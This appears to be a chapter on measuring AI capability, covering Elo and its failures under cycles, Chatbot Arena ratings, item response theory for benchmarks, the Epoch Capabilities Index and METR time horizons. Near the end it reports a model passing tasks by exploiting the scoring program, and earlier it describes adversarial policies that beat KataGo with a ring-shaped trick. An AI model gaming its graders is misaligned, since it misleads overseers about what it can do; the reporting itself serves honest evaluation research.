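Strength and Elo both rely on Good's assumption that odds multiply, and real results can break it even when there is a clear best player. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, give a family of three-player examples. In one, the first player is the best, beating each of the others by 60 games to 40, and the second beats the third by 95 to 5. If odds multiplied, the first player would beat the third at 28.5 to 1, but the actual odds are 1.5 to 1.

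When every player plays every other player the same number of times, fitted Elo ratings rank players by total wins. The first player has 120 wins and the second has 135, so Elo rates the second player about 39 points higher. It predicts that the second player will win 56 percent of their games against the first, but the true figure is 40 percent.

Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a second number, which measures how consistently they beat weaker players and lose to stronger ones. They tested this by hiding a fifth of the pairings in a range of games and predicting the results. Their method generally predicted better than Elo, with the largest gains in games such as Kuhn poker, where strategies tend to form loops in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Quoridor, extra numbers didn't improve the predictions, and the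 researchers couldn't explain why. In large collections of human games, they found that elite chess players fell into a consistent order when the analysis included only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times. Players of StarCraft II, a strategy video game, did so less clearly, even with more than 200 games per pair.

When players beat each other in a cycle, no ranking of them is right. Rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, so Elo predicts an even contest between rock and paper, though paper always wins. In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) tested Elo's predictions on a cycle that earlier research had observed among three Go programs. They fitted ratings to eight programs, including those three. Two of the three were versions of AlphaGo, one using only its value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other using only its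 policy network, which suggests moves. The third was an older program called Zen.

| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first | Elo prediction | Elo with two extra numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The extended version predicted all three correctly, but it had more parameters to fit to the same few results.

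Ratings can also depend on who else is in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that adding copies of a program can inflate the ratings of programs that usually beat it. Suppose Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper, and Paper beats Rock, each 90 percent of the time. With equal numbers of games, all three programs have the same rating. Adding a second copy of Scissors puts Rock about 140 points above Paper, which implies that Rock would win 70 percent of their games, although it still wins only 10 percent. If odds multiplied as the model assumes, the extra copy would make the ratings more precise without changing the expected gaps between them.

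Even without cycles, ratings from two pools of players aren't comparable if the pools never play each other, because each pool's zero point is arbitrary. A chess player rated 2,000 on one website may be much weaker than a player rated 2,000 on another.

Cycles may matter less among the best players. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that many games are shaped like a spinning top, where height is overall strength and width is the number of cycles at that strength. They found this shape in all nine games they examined. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in over 10,000 records of human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with the strongest cycles at middle ratings. But a pool of ordinary players contains few opponents designed to exploit one champion, so cycles at the top could easily go unnoticed.

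### Weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built such opponents for Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo at settings that make it far stronger than any human, but human amateurs could beat them easily. Their most effective trick was to lead KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. Human experts learned to use the trick without a computer's help.

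A win rate of 97 percent corresponds to a gap of about 600 Elo points. Based on these games alone, the attacker would rate 600 points above KataGo, KataGo far above human amateurs, and the amateurs above the attacker, so no single rating per player can fit all the results.

The weakness has been hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped known attacks, but none held up against newly trained attackers. KataGo's high rating still predicts its results well against ordinary opponents, but poorly against somebody looking for its worst mistake.

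### Ratings from votes on chatbots

Chatbot Arena applies the same mathematics to language models. A visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) reports that the site collected over two million votes on more than 150 models in its first year. The votes take the place of game results, so a model's rating measures how often these visitors, asking their own questions, prefer its replies. It doesn't directly measure whether the replies are correct.

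A gap in Elo points may not imply the same odds as it does in chess. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, describes fitting the ratings by logistic regression, multiplying the results by 400 and adding 1,000. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, a 400-point gap would mean odds of only 2.7 to 1, compared with 10 to 1 in chess. Converting the results to base 10 before multiplying gives the chess scale. The choice of base doesn't affect the ranking, but anyone who converts a gap in points into a win rate needs to know which base was used.

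Voters also often call a tie, which the basic model doesn't allow. One common fix counts a tie as half a win for each side. A hundred ties then count the same as 50 wins each, although the ties suggest that the replies were equally good and the split wins suggest that voters disagreed. Ameli and colleagues tried two standard models with a separate probability for ties, and both missed the observed ties by more than 10 percent. Letting the chance of a tie vary from pair to pair cut that error about a hundredfold and improved the fit to wins and losses.

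Easy questions can put a ceiling on the ratings. Suppose that 80 percent of visitors' questions are so easy that voters choose between two good models at random, and that the better model always wins the vote on the other 20 percent. It then wins 60 percent of all votes, which corresponds to a gap of 70 Elo points, and no further improvement on the hard questions can raise its win rate. If a third model beats the better one in the same way, the odds multiply under Bradley-Terry, so the third model should beat the weakest at 2.25 to 1, or 69 percent of the time. But it wins only 60 percent, because voters still choose at random on the easy questions. The Elo scale has no upper limit, but a small gap between two chatbots may mean that visitors ask questions that both can answer.

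Developers can also inflate a rating by choosing which results to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 equally good variants each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest-rated one will, on average, be rated about 20 points too high by chance. Basing the published rating only on votes cast after the variant was chosen would remove that advantage.

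## Why a test says little about its strongest takers: item response theory

A rating system for games also works for examinations if each item counts as an opponent, which a test-taker beats by answering correctly and loses to by answering wrongly. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that work this way. They place test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale, and can be used to calculate how precisely a particular test can measure a particular test-taker.

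### From one parameter to four

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960. Each test-taker has an ability θ and each item a difficulty b, both in logits, and

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

The gap θ − b is therefore the log-odds of success. If we call e^θ the strength of the test-taker and e^b the strength of the item, the formula becomes e^θ / (e^θ + e^b), which is the Bradley-Terry rule. The Rasch model has the same form as Elo, with one logit equal to about 174 Elo points. The main difference is that items are compared only with test-takers, never with each other. As with Elo, the zero point is arbitrary.

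In the Rasch model, an extra logit of ability raises the log-odds of success by the same amount on every item. The two-parameter model instead gives each item its own discrimination a, which multiplies the gap θ − b between ability and difficulty. If a is 0.5, a test-taker one logit above an item's difficulty has a 62 percent chance of success, and one a logit below has a 38 percent chance. If a is 2, the chances are 88 and 12 percent. An item with high discrimination therefore better separates people just above its difficulty from people just below it.

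The third and fourth parameters are the guessing floor c and the upper limit d from the adjusted log-odds, but now each item has its own:

P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If d is 0.98, even the most able test-taker fails the item one time in fifty, perhaps because of carelessness or ambiguous wording. Setting d to 1, c to 0 and a to 1 recovers the Rasch model.

For language models, discrimination seems to matter much more than the guessing floor or the upper limit. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared the versions with one, two and three parameters on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and on the multiple-choice test MMLU. On the English MGSM problems, adding discrimination reduced the misfit per answer (the negative log-likelihood) from 0.420 to 0.383, and adding guessing as well reduced it only to 0.381. In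 *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested all four versions on the answers of up to 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. They rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight. By a common criterion, a guessing floor improved the fit on one benchmark, and an upper limit improved it on none.

This is weak evidence that the upper limit is 1. Even if 100 of the models have abilities far above an item's difficulty, a limit of 0.99 adds only about one failure to that item's results, too few to distinguish from chance.

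### Deriving test information

Let x be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the Rasch model, the log-likelihood of an ability θ, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed answer, is

ℓ(θ) = x(θ − b) − ln(1 + e^(θ − b))

Its slope is x − P, where P is the chance of a right answer, and the slope falls at the rate P(1 − P) as θ increases. A fast fall means that the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, so only a narrow range of abilities fits the answer well. Statisticians call this rate the Fisher information. If the answers are independent once ability is fixed, the log-likelihoods of separate items add up, and so does their information:

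I(θ) = Σ Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

SE(θ) = 1 / √I(θ)

In the two-parameter model, θ − b becomes a(θ − b). Each of the two differentiations brings out a factor of a, so the test information is

I(θ) = Σ aᵢ² Pᵢ(1 − Pᵢ)

An item gives the most information about a test-taker whose ability equals its difficulty. Its information there is a²/4, where a is the item's discrimination. Doubling a quadruples that peak but also narrows it. For a test-taker whose ability is 2.3 logits above an item's difficulty, the information is 0.04 if a = 2, about half what it is if a = 1.

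When an item is very easy for a test-taker, P is close to 1, and the item's information, P(1 − P), is roughly the chance of failure. Under the Rasch model, each further logit of ability divides this chance by about 2.7, so on a test where every item is easy, the information shrinks exponentially as ability grows. The examiner learns almost nothing from a correct answer because the test-taker was almost certain to give it.

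A test of 100 Rasch items of equal difficulty has information 100 P(1 − P), the same quantity that determined the precision of log-odds earlier.

| Expected accuracy | Ability above difficulty | Test information | Standard error in logits | Standard error in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 25 | 0.2 | 35 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 9 | 0.33 | 58 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.99 | 1.0 | 175 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 0.10 | 3.2 | 550 |

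The last row is only a rough guide, because a system with an expected accuracy of 99.9 percent has a 90 percent chance of getting all 100 items right, and the ability that best fits a perfect score is infinite.

To measure that system with a standard error of 0.2, an examiner would need about 25,000 items of the same kind, or only 100 items that are 6.9 logits harder. Even a few harder items make the estimate much more precise. For the system that scores 99 percent, if ten of the 100 items matched its ability, those ten would contribute 2.5 to the test information and the other ninety only 0.9.

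### Information in language-model benchmarks

*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) plotted information curves for three multiple-choice benchmarks: BoolQ (two options per question), HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) and ARC Challenge (science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI). It used 6,612 snapshots of small language models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The ARC Challenge curve has a pronounced peak, while the BoolQ and HellaSwag curves are low and flat. On those two benchmarks, the ability estimates failed to predict which training data would produce the best larger model.

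Truong and colleagues attribute the low information curves to items that are too similar in difficulty. The standard deviation of difficulty is 0.19 on BoolQ and 0.29 on HellaSwag, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge. But similar difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because 100 Rasch items produce their highest possible peak when they are all equally difficult. A low, flat curve points to weak discrimination. If each of those 100 items had a discrimination of 0.3, the peak would be 2.25 instead of 25, and the test would measure nobody well. These models were also far too weak to be near the top of the benchmarks, so the low curves aren't a ceiling effect.

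In *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) fitted the four-parameter model to the answers of 12 language models on 29,309 items from 11 benchmarks. The share of items with almost no information (below 0.0001) was 44.4 percent at the median ability and 88.0 percent at the strongest model's ability. When uncertainty in the abilities was taken into account, only 2 of the 66 possible pairs of models could be ranked with 95 percent confidence.

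Twelve models, several of them from 2023, are very few for estimating four parameters per item. When Mandujano Reyes averaged over the uncertainty in each item's difficulty, the share of items that give almost no information at the top of the ability scale fell from 88.0 to 6.5 percent. Twelve sets of answers are probably too few to tell which of the seemingly easy items are hard enough to be useful.

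### Perfect scores

The usual way to estimate ability is maximum likelihood, which picks the ability that makes the observed answers most probable. For a perfect score, the likelihood is the product of the chances of getting each item right. Each chance rises with ability, so the product also rises and never reaches a maximum. *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* shows this with a two-item test.

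Analysts who need a finite number usually add a prior. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then take the ability at which likelihood times prior is highest. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses another method, Warm's weighted likelihood, to score models on complete benchmarks. Warm's method corrects a bias in maximum likelihood and gives finite estimates even for scores of zero or 100%. For Rasch items of equal difficulty, it gives the same result as the half-count correction for log-odds.

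Suppose that a system gets all 100 items right on the test in the table above and that each prior is centred on the items' difficulty.

| Method | Estimated ability above difficulty | Accuracy implied |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | Infinite | 100% |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 1 | 3.4 | 96.6% |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 2 | 4.5 | 98.9% |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 3 | 5.2 | 99.4% |
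| Warm's weighted likelihood | 5.3 | 99.5% |

When a system answers all 100 questions correctly, the 95 percent lower bound described earlier is about 3.5 logits. With the narrowest prior, the estimate is slightly below that bound, because a system so far above the average is extremely unlikely under that prior.

*Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores* defends keeping such estimates close to the test's range, because a person would have been given the test only if it seemed relevant to them. This reasoning is sensible for a school that gives ten-year-olds a test for ten-year-olds, but much less convincing when a developer runs a new AI system on a benchmark from five years ago because it always reports that benchmark.

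If there is no guessing, an upper limit below 1 on the probability of a right answer doesn't change the ability estimate for a perfect score. Setting the limit, d, to 0.99 for every item multiplies the likelihood of 100 right answers by 0.99^100 at every ability, so the same ability still fits best once the prior is added. The limit does change the estimate when there are mistakes. For 99 right answers out of 100, the maximum-likelihood ability is 4.6 logits above the items' difficulty with a limit of 1, but infinite with a limit of 0.99, because even a test-taker of unlimited ability would then miss one item in 100 on average.

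The limit therefore keeps a slip from lowering a strong test-taker's ability estimate too much. For a system 6.9 logits above an item, a mistake on that item pulls the estimate down about one-eleventh as much with a limit of 0.99 as with a limit of 1. But the examiner can no longer tell whether a mistake reflects a lack of ability. In the 100-item example, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.99 raises the standard error from 1.0 to 1.4 logits for the system 4.6 logits above the items, and from 3.2 to 10.5 for the one 6.9 logits above.

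### Equal accuracy and different ability

Under the Rasch model, two systems with the same number of right answers on the same items always get the same ability, whichever items they got right. In the two-parameter model, the maximum-likelihood ability is the one that satisfies

Σ aᵢxᵢ = Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ)

so each right answer counts in proportion to the item's discrimination. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that two models with equal accuracy can therefore get different abilities if their mistakes are on items with different discriminations.

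For example, a test might have ten items with a difficulty of 0, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with 0.5. One system gets four of the high-discrimination items and two of the low-discrimination items right, and another gets two and four right. Both score 60 percent, but their estimated abilities are 0.57 and −0.05. The items are all equally hard, so the difference comes entirely from discrimination.

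Li and colleagues found such pairs among more than 3,000 language models. Two models that both scored 83.3 percent on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, had estimated abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first had done better on the harder items, which were also more discriminating. When they ranked the models by ability instead of accuracy, 23 percent moved by more than ten places on the mathematics test GSM8K and 31 percent on HellaSwag. Ten places is a small move in a list of thousands, where many models are nearly tied.

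The new rankings seem somewhat more reliable. Li and colleagues split each benchmark's items at random into two halves and ranked the models on each half. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.943 for accuracy and 0.981 for ability on WinoGrande, and 0.985 for accuracy and 0.993 for ability on GSM8K.

Jo and Wilson argue more broadly that the chosen statistical model defines what ability means in IRT. Analysts estimate an item's discrimination from a particular population of language models, so it isn't a fixed property of the item, and weighting by it is open to dispute. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that language models can differ systematically in which items favour them. A single ability can't represent a language model that is unusually good at one kind of question and unusually bad at another, so the paper adds a term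 to the Rasch model for the distance between each language model and each item on a map.

### Adaptive testing

Items are most informative when their difficulty is near the test-taker's ability, so a computerised adaptive test selects them during the test. It starts with an item of medium difficulty, updates its estimate of ability after each answer, and then selects the unused item with the most information at the new estimate. It stops after a fixed number of items or when the standard error is small enough. Analysts must first estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination from other test-takers' answers.

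In Li and colleagues' version, the program picks each item at random from the five most informative and uses between 30 and 500 items in total. With a target standard error of 0.1, it needed an average of 41 of HellaSwag's 5,600 items. The resulting ability estimates differed from those based on all the items by 0.157 on average, about twice the difference expected from a standard error of 0.1.

A possible reason is that the items aren't independent, so adding up their information counts some evidence twice. If a 100-item test consisted of 50 pairs of near-duplicates, its true standard error would be about 40 percent larger than the formula gives. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 4,000 models and found such dependence among benchmark items, even after accounting for the models' abilities.

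In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing test items adaptively delays saturation. They followed six language models through training and measured how steadily each score rose from one snapshot to the next, using a rank correlation in which 1 means a rise at every step. With 50 random items per benchmark, the average correlation was 0.62 for accuracy and 0.69 for IRT ability, which puts the same answers on a scale with no upper limit. Choosing the 50 items adaptively raised the correlation for IRT ability to 0.86, a much larger gain.

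During the last 30 percent of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random HellaSwag items only fluctuated, while its ability estimated from 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. Adaptive selection also avoided items with a wrong answer key, which tend to have low discrimination. On MMLU, random sets of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and adaptive sets 0.01.

But an adaptive test can only choose from the items in its bank. If a system's ability is five logits above the hardest item, even the best item has a Rasch information of 0.0066, and it would take about 3,800 such items to reach a standard error of 0.2. If the items matched the system's ability, 100 would be enough. Hofmann and colleagues describe a related problem with items that no earlier system solved. The fitted item response model gives them all the same maximum difficulty, although some may be far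 harder than others. A new system that outperforms all its predecessors quickly reaches these items, and the test can't precisely estimate its ability relative to them.

The item bank also becomes less accurate for newer models in less extreme cases. Li and colleagues estimated item parameters for the ARC science questions from models released before May 2024, then used those parameters to measure the ability of later models. At the strictest precision setting, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random.

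*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether transcripts of solved items could make up for a lack of hard ones, but it still measures the models' true ability on items that at least one of the three best earlier models had not solved. Someone has to write those harder items and then find their difficulty on the old scale, which requires results that connect the new items to the old ones. If the old models fail every new item and the new models solve every old one, the difference in difficulty between the two sets could be almost any size.

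## Scales without a top for AI systems: the Epoch index and time horizons

Researchers keep replacing old benchmarks with harder ones, so an AI system from 2020 and one from 2026 may have no test in common on which both score between 10 and 90 percent. Two organisations maintain scales meant to cover the whole period. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, links many benchmarks using the results of models tested on more than one. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, places tasks on a scale by how long they take people.

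### How the Epoch Capabilities Index connects benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It works like the two-parameter model in item response theory, except that each "item" is a whole benchmark:

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. If a benchmark's items are all about equally hard, its slope is steep and models go quickly from failing it to saturating it. Ho and colleagues used average scores because answers to individual items aren't available for many benchmarks.

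Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. An older model scores 90 percent on the easy one and 20 percent on the hard one, so its ability is 2.20 units above the difficulty of the first and 1.39 below that of the second. The hard benchmark is therefore 3.58 units more difficult. A newer model has never taken the easy benchmark but scores 60 percent on the hard one, so its ability is 0.41 units above the hard benchmark's difficulty. That puts the newer model 1.79 units ahead of the older one and implies that it would score about 98 percent on the easy benchmark.

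In practice the slopes are also unknown. If the hard benchmark's slope were 2, each logit on it would equal half a unit, and the newer model's lead would shrink to 0.90. Finding the ratio of the slopes requires at least two models tested on both benchmarks, so that the gap between them on one can be compared with the gap on the other.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They estimated every capability, difficulty and slope together by minimising the squared errors in the scores plus a small penalty on large parameter values.

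As with Elo, the zero is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, to 0 and its slope to 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers mean nothing in isolation, but Epoch AI intends a gap of a given size to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

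The public index combines results from Epoch AI's own test runs, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may report only their best results, and the other two sources help to offset that. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get an ECI value. Chatbot ratings like those from Chatbot Arena don't qualify, because the equation requires scores between 0 and 1.

### The trend and the fit

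Among models that set a new record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). A year's gain is about half the difference between GPT-4, estimated at 1.60, and GPT-5, estimated at 2.65. In ECI points, 0.55 units is about 13 or 16, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet one uses for the conversion.

Later estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, and OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). These figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the difference between them is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

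The method doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't force capability to rise in a straight line over time. Extending the line from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models, probably because developers began to train models to reason at length before answering. Ho and colleagues also used the index to estimate how quickly training methods improve. Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but estimates for three families of models ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold.

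A model's ECI, a single number, predicts its benchmark scores fairly well. The predictions account for an average of 71 percent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 percent on those with more than 40. Some of the errors differ by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Models from a developer that concentrates on one kind of task can therefore have a lower ECI than their best results would suggest.

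The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering both would make it count twice, although no AI model had answered any new questions. To address this, Ho and colleagues suggest fitting the statistical model to individual questions.

### A model above every benchmark

ECI has no maximum, but a model far above every benchmark is as hard to place as a strong test-taker on an easy test. If the hardest benchmark has a slope of 3, a rise from 99 to 99.5 percent adds 0.23 units, or five months of progress at 0.55 units a year. The next full year of progress would raise the score only from 99.5 to 99.9 percent, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide that gain.

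The fitting method also gives these small differences very little weight. It minimises squared errors in the scores themselves, so predicting 99.5 percent for a model that scored 99.9 adds almost nothing to the total error, even though the two scores are a year apart in the example. If a model got full marks on everything, its place on the scale would depend on how strongly the method penalises large values, much as the ability estimate for a perfect examination score depends on the prior.

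Faulty items can keep the estimate too low. The equation assumes that scores on every benchmark can reach 100 percent, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a benchmark can lower the ceiling. If errors stop even a perfect model at 94 percent on the benchmark with a slope of 3, the estimate from that benchmark can never be more than 0.92 units above the benchmark's difficulty. Without harder benchmarks, the index would level off even if the models kept improving.

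Adding harder benchmarks restores the upper end of the scale, but only gradually. When most models score close to zero on a new benchmark, its difficulty is as uncertain as the ability of a model that scores close to 100 percent. Ho and colleagues think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The capability estimate for the first model to do well on one may be too high until more results arrive. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new data come in, so a model's value can shift slightly even when nobody has retested it.

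### METR's time horizon

METR's scale measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, rather than by other models' scores. METR first timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of software and research-engineering tasks and on 66 new, shorter tasks. If a task takes these people two hours, its length is two hours, however long the AI system takes.

METR then has an AI system attempt the tasks, and fits a logistic curve to its success rates against the logarithm of task length. If t is the length of a task,

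P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets the steepness of the curve and h is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half. Written in log-odds, the curve is β(ln h − ln t), so this is an item response model with ln t as the difficulty and ln h as the ability.

Suppose a system completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. Its log-odds are 1.39 and −1.39, and a straight line between them crosses zero at four hours, which is halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale. The system therefore has a four-hour horizon, even if it never attempted a four-hour task.

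Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several well-known models:

| Model | Release | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 4.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6. Over the full series, which starts with GPT-2, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days, or about 6.4 months.

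The two scales agree quite well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between their capability estimates and the logarithm of METR's horizons, using about 60 percent of the models that had both and keeping the rest to check it. The line accounted for 85 percent of the variation:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which has a capability of 1.60, and about 3 hours for GPT-5. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units of capability, or about 5 ECI points, so a gain of 14 points a year would double the horizon roughly every four months. The agreement between the two scales is some evidence that neither is an artifact of its method. But both include coding tests, so a model trained heavily on coding could rise on both.

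### Task length as a Bradley-Terry strength

The researcher Jacob Hilton, in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, treats each attempt as a contest between the system and the task. If the task's strength is its length t and the system's strength is h, the Bradley-Terry rule gives

P(success) = h / (h + t)

Dividing the top and bottom by h gives METR's curve with β equal to 1. The odds of success are then h/t, so a system with a four-hour horizon has even odds on a four-hour task, 2 to 1 odds on a two-hour task and 1 to 2 odds on an eight-hour task. On this view, a time horizon is a strength measured in hours, and its logarithm is an Elo rating.

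If the risk of making a fatal mistake were constant over time, the chance of success would halve with each additional h hours. It would be 25 percent at twice the horizon and 0.1 percent at ten times the horizon, compared with 33 percent and 9 percent under Bradley-Terry. But suppose that the risk per hour, λ, differs between tasks and follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1/h. The chance of success on a task of length t is then e^(−λt), which averages to exactly h/(h + t) over all values of λ. The Bradley-Terry rule could therefore be right for a varied set of tasks even if the risk is constant within each task.

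Hilton's check is whether the slopes fitted to METR's data are close to 1. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success and 27 minutes at 80 percent. With a slope of 1, the 80 percent horizon would be a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, or 72 minutes. The reported figures imply a slope of about 0.58. At that slope, doubling the length of a task divides the model's odds of success by 1.5 instead of 2, and doubling the horizon adds about 70 Elo points instead of 120.

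The idea still works with a slope other than 1 if all systems share that slope, since t^β can then serve as the task's strength. If the slopes differ, no single number ranks the systems at every task length. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50 percent horizon METR had recorded at the time, but its 80 percent horizon was about the same as those of older models.

### When the tasks are too short

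A time horizon has no maximum, but METR has to estimate it from tasks of limited length. To find the task length at which a system's success rate crosses 50 percent, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Time Horizon 1.1 uses the same method with a larger set of tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

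Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, and its estimated time horizon is 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that range are about 15 months of progress apart. The upper limit is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is 2.4 times the lower limit, because METR had too few long tasks to rule out a very long horizon. Lee quotes METR researcher David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

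The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice the 6 hours estimated for GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. Since 6 hours is well within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the apparent jump may be partly noise. But both models attempted tasks from the same set, so which one is better is probably clearer than the interval suggests, although the size of the difference remains uncertain.

Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, reached the upper end of the range METR can measure, roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR reported the model's time horizon as at least 16 hours because it considers longer measurements unreliable with the tasks it used. The figure is therefore a lower bound, like the bound on the log-odds after a perfect score.

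Cheating is another problem, because a system can sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. In June 2026, METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours under a third method. METR considered none of these values robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, equivalent to about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. With so few long tasks, reclassifying some attempts can greatly shift the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

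Longer tasks would help, but a precise measurement would need many of them. With a slope of 0.58, even a task of exactly the right length adds only about 0.09 to the test information. With 30 such tasks, one attempt at each and a known slope, the 95 percent interval would extend by a factor of 3.4 in each direction. Narrowing that to a factor of 1.5 would take about 270 tasks.

Timing people on so many long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. At that rate, 270 tasks would take about 17,000 hours and cost more than five million dollars, not including the work of writing them.

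METR extended its scale in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds a new index, the MCI, to METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Estimated lengths are easier to get than timed ones, but any error in them carries over to the horizon. If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be.

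### What time horizons leave out

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task automatically, which leaves less room for open-ended work and judgement. The system never has to cooperate or compete with others. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource efficiently, and very few penalize a single mistake heavily. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a system could do any job that takes a person 12 hours.

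Witkin adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. If a practised employee would finish every task in half the time, every horizon is twice as long as it would be if METR had timed employees. The doubling time would stay the same, because all the horizons would change by the same factor. But if the people METR timed were slow only on the long tasks, the trend would look too steep.

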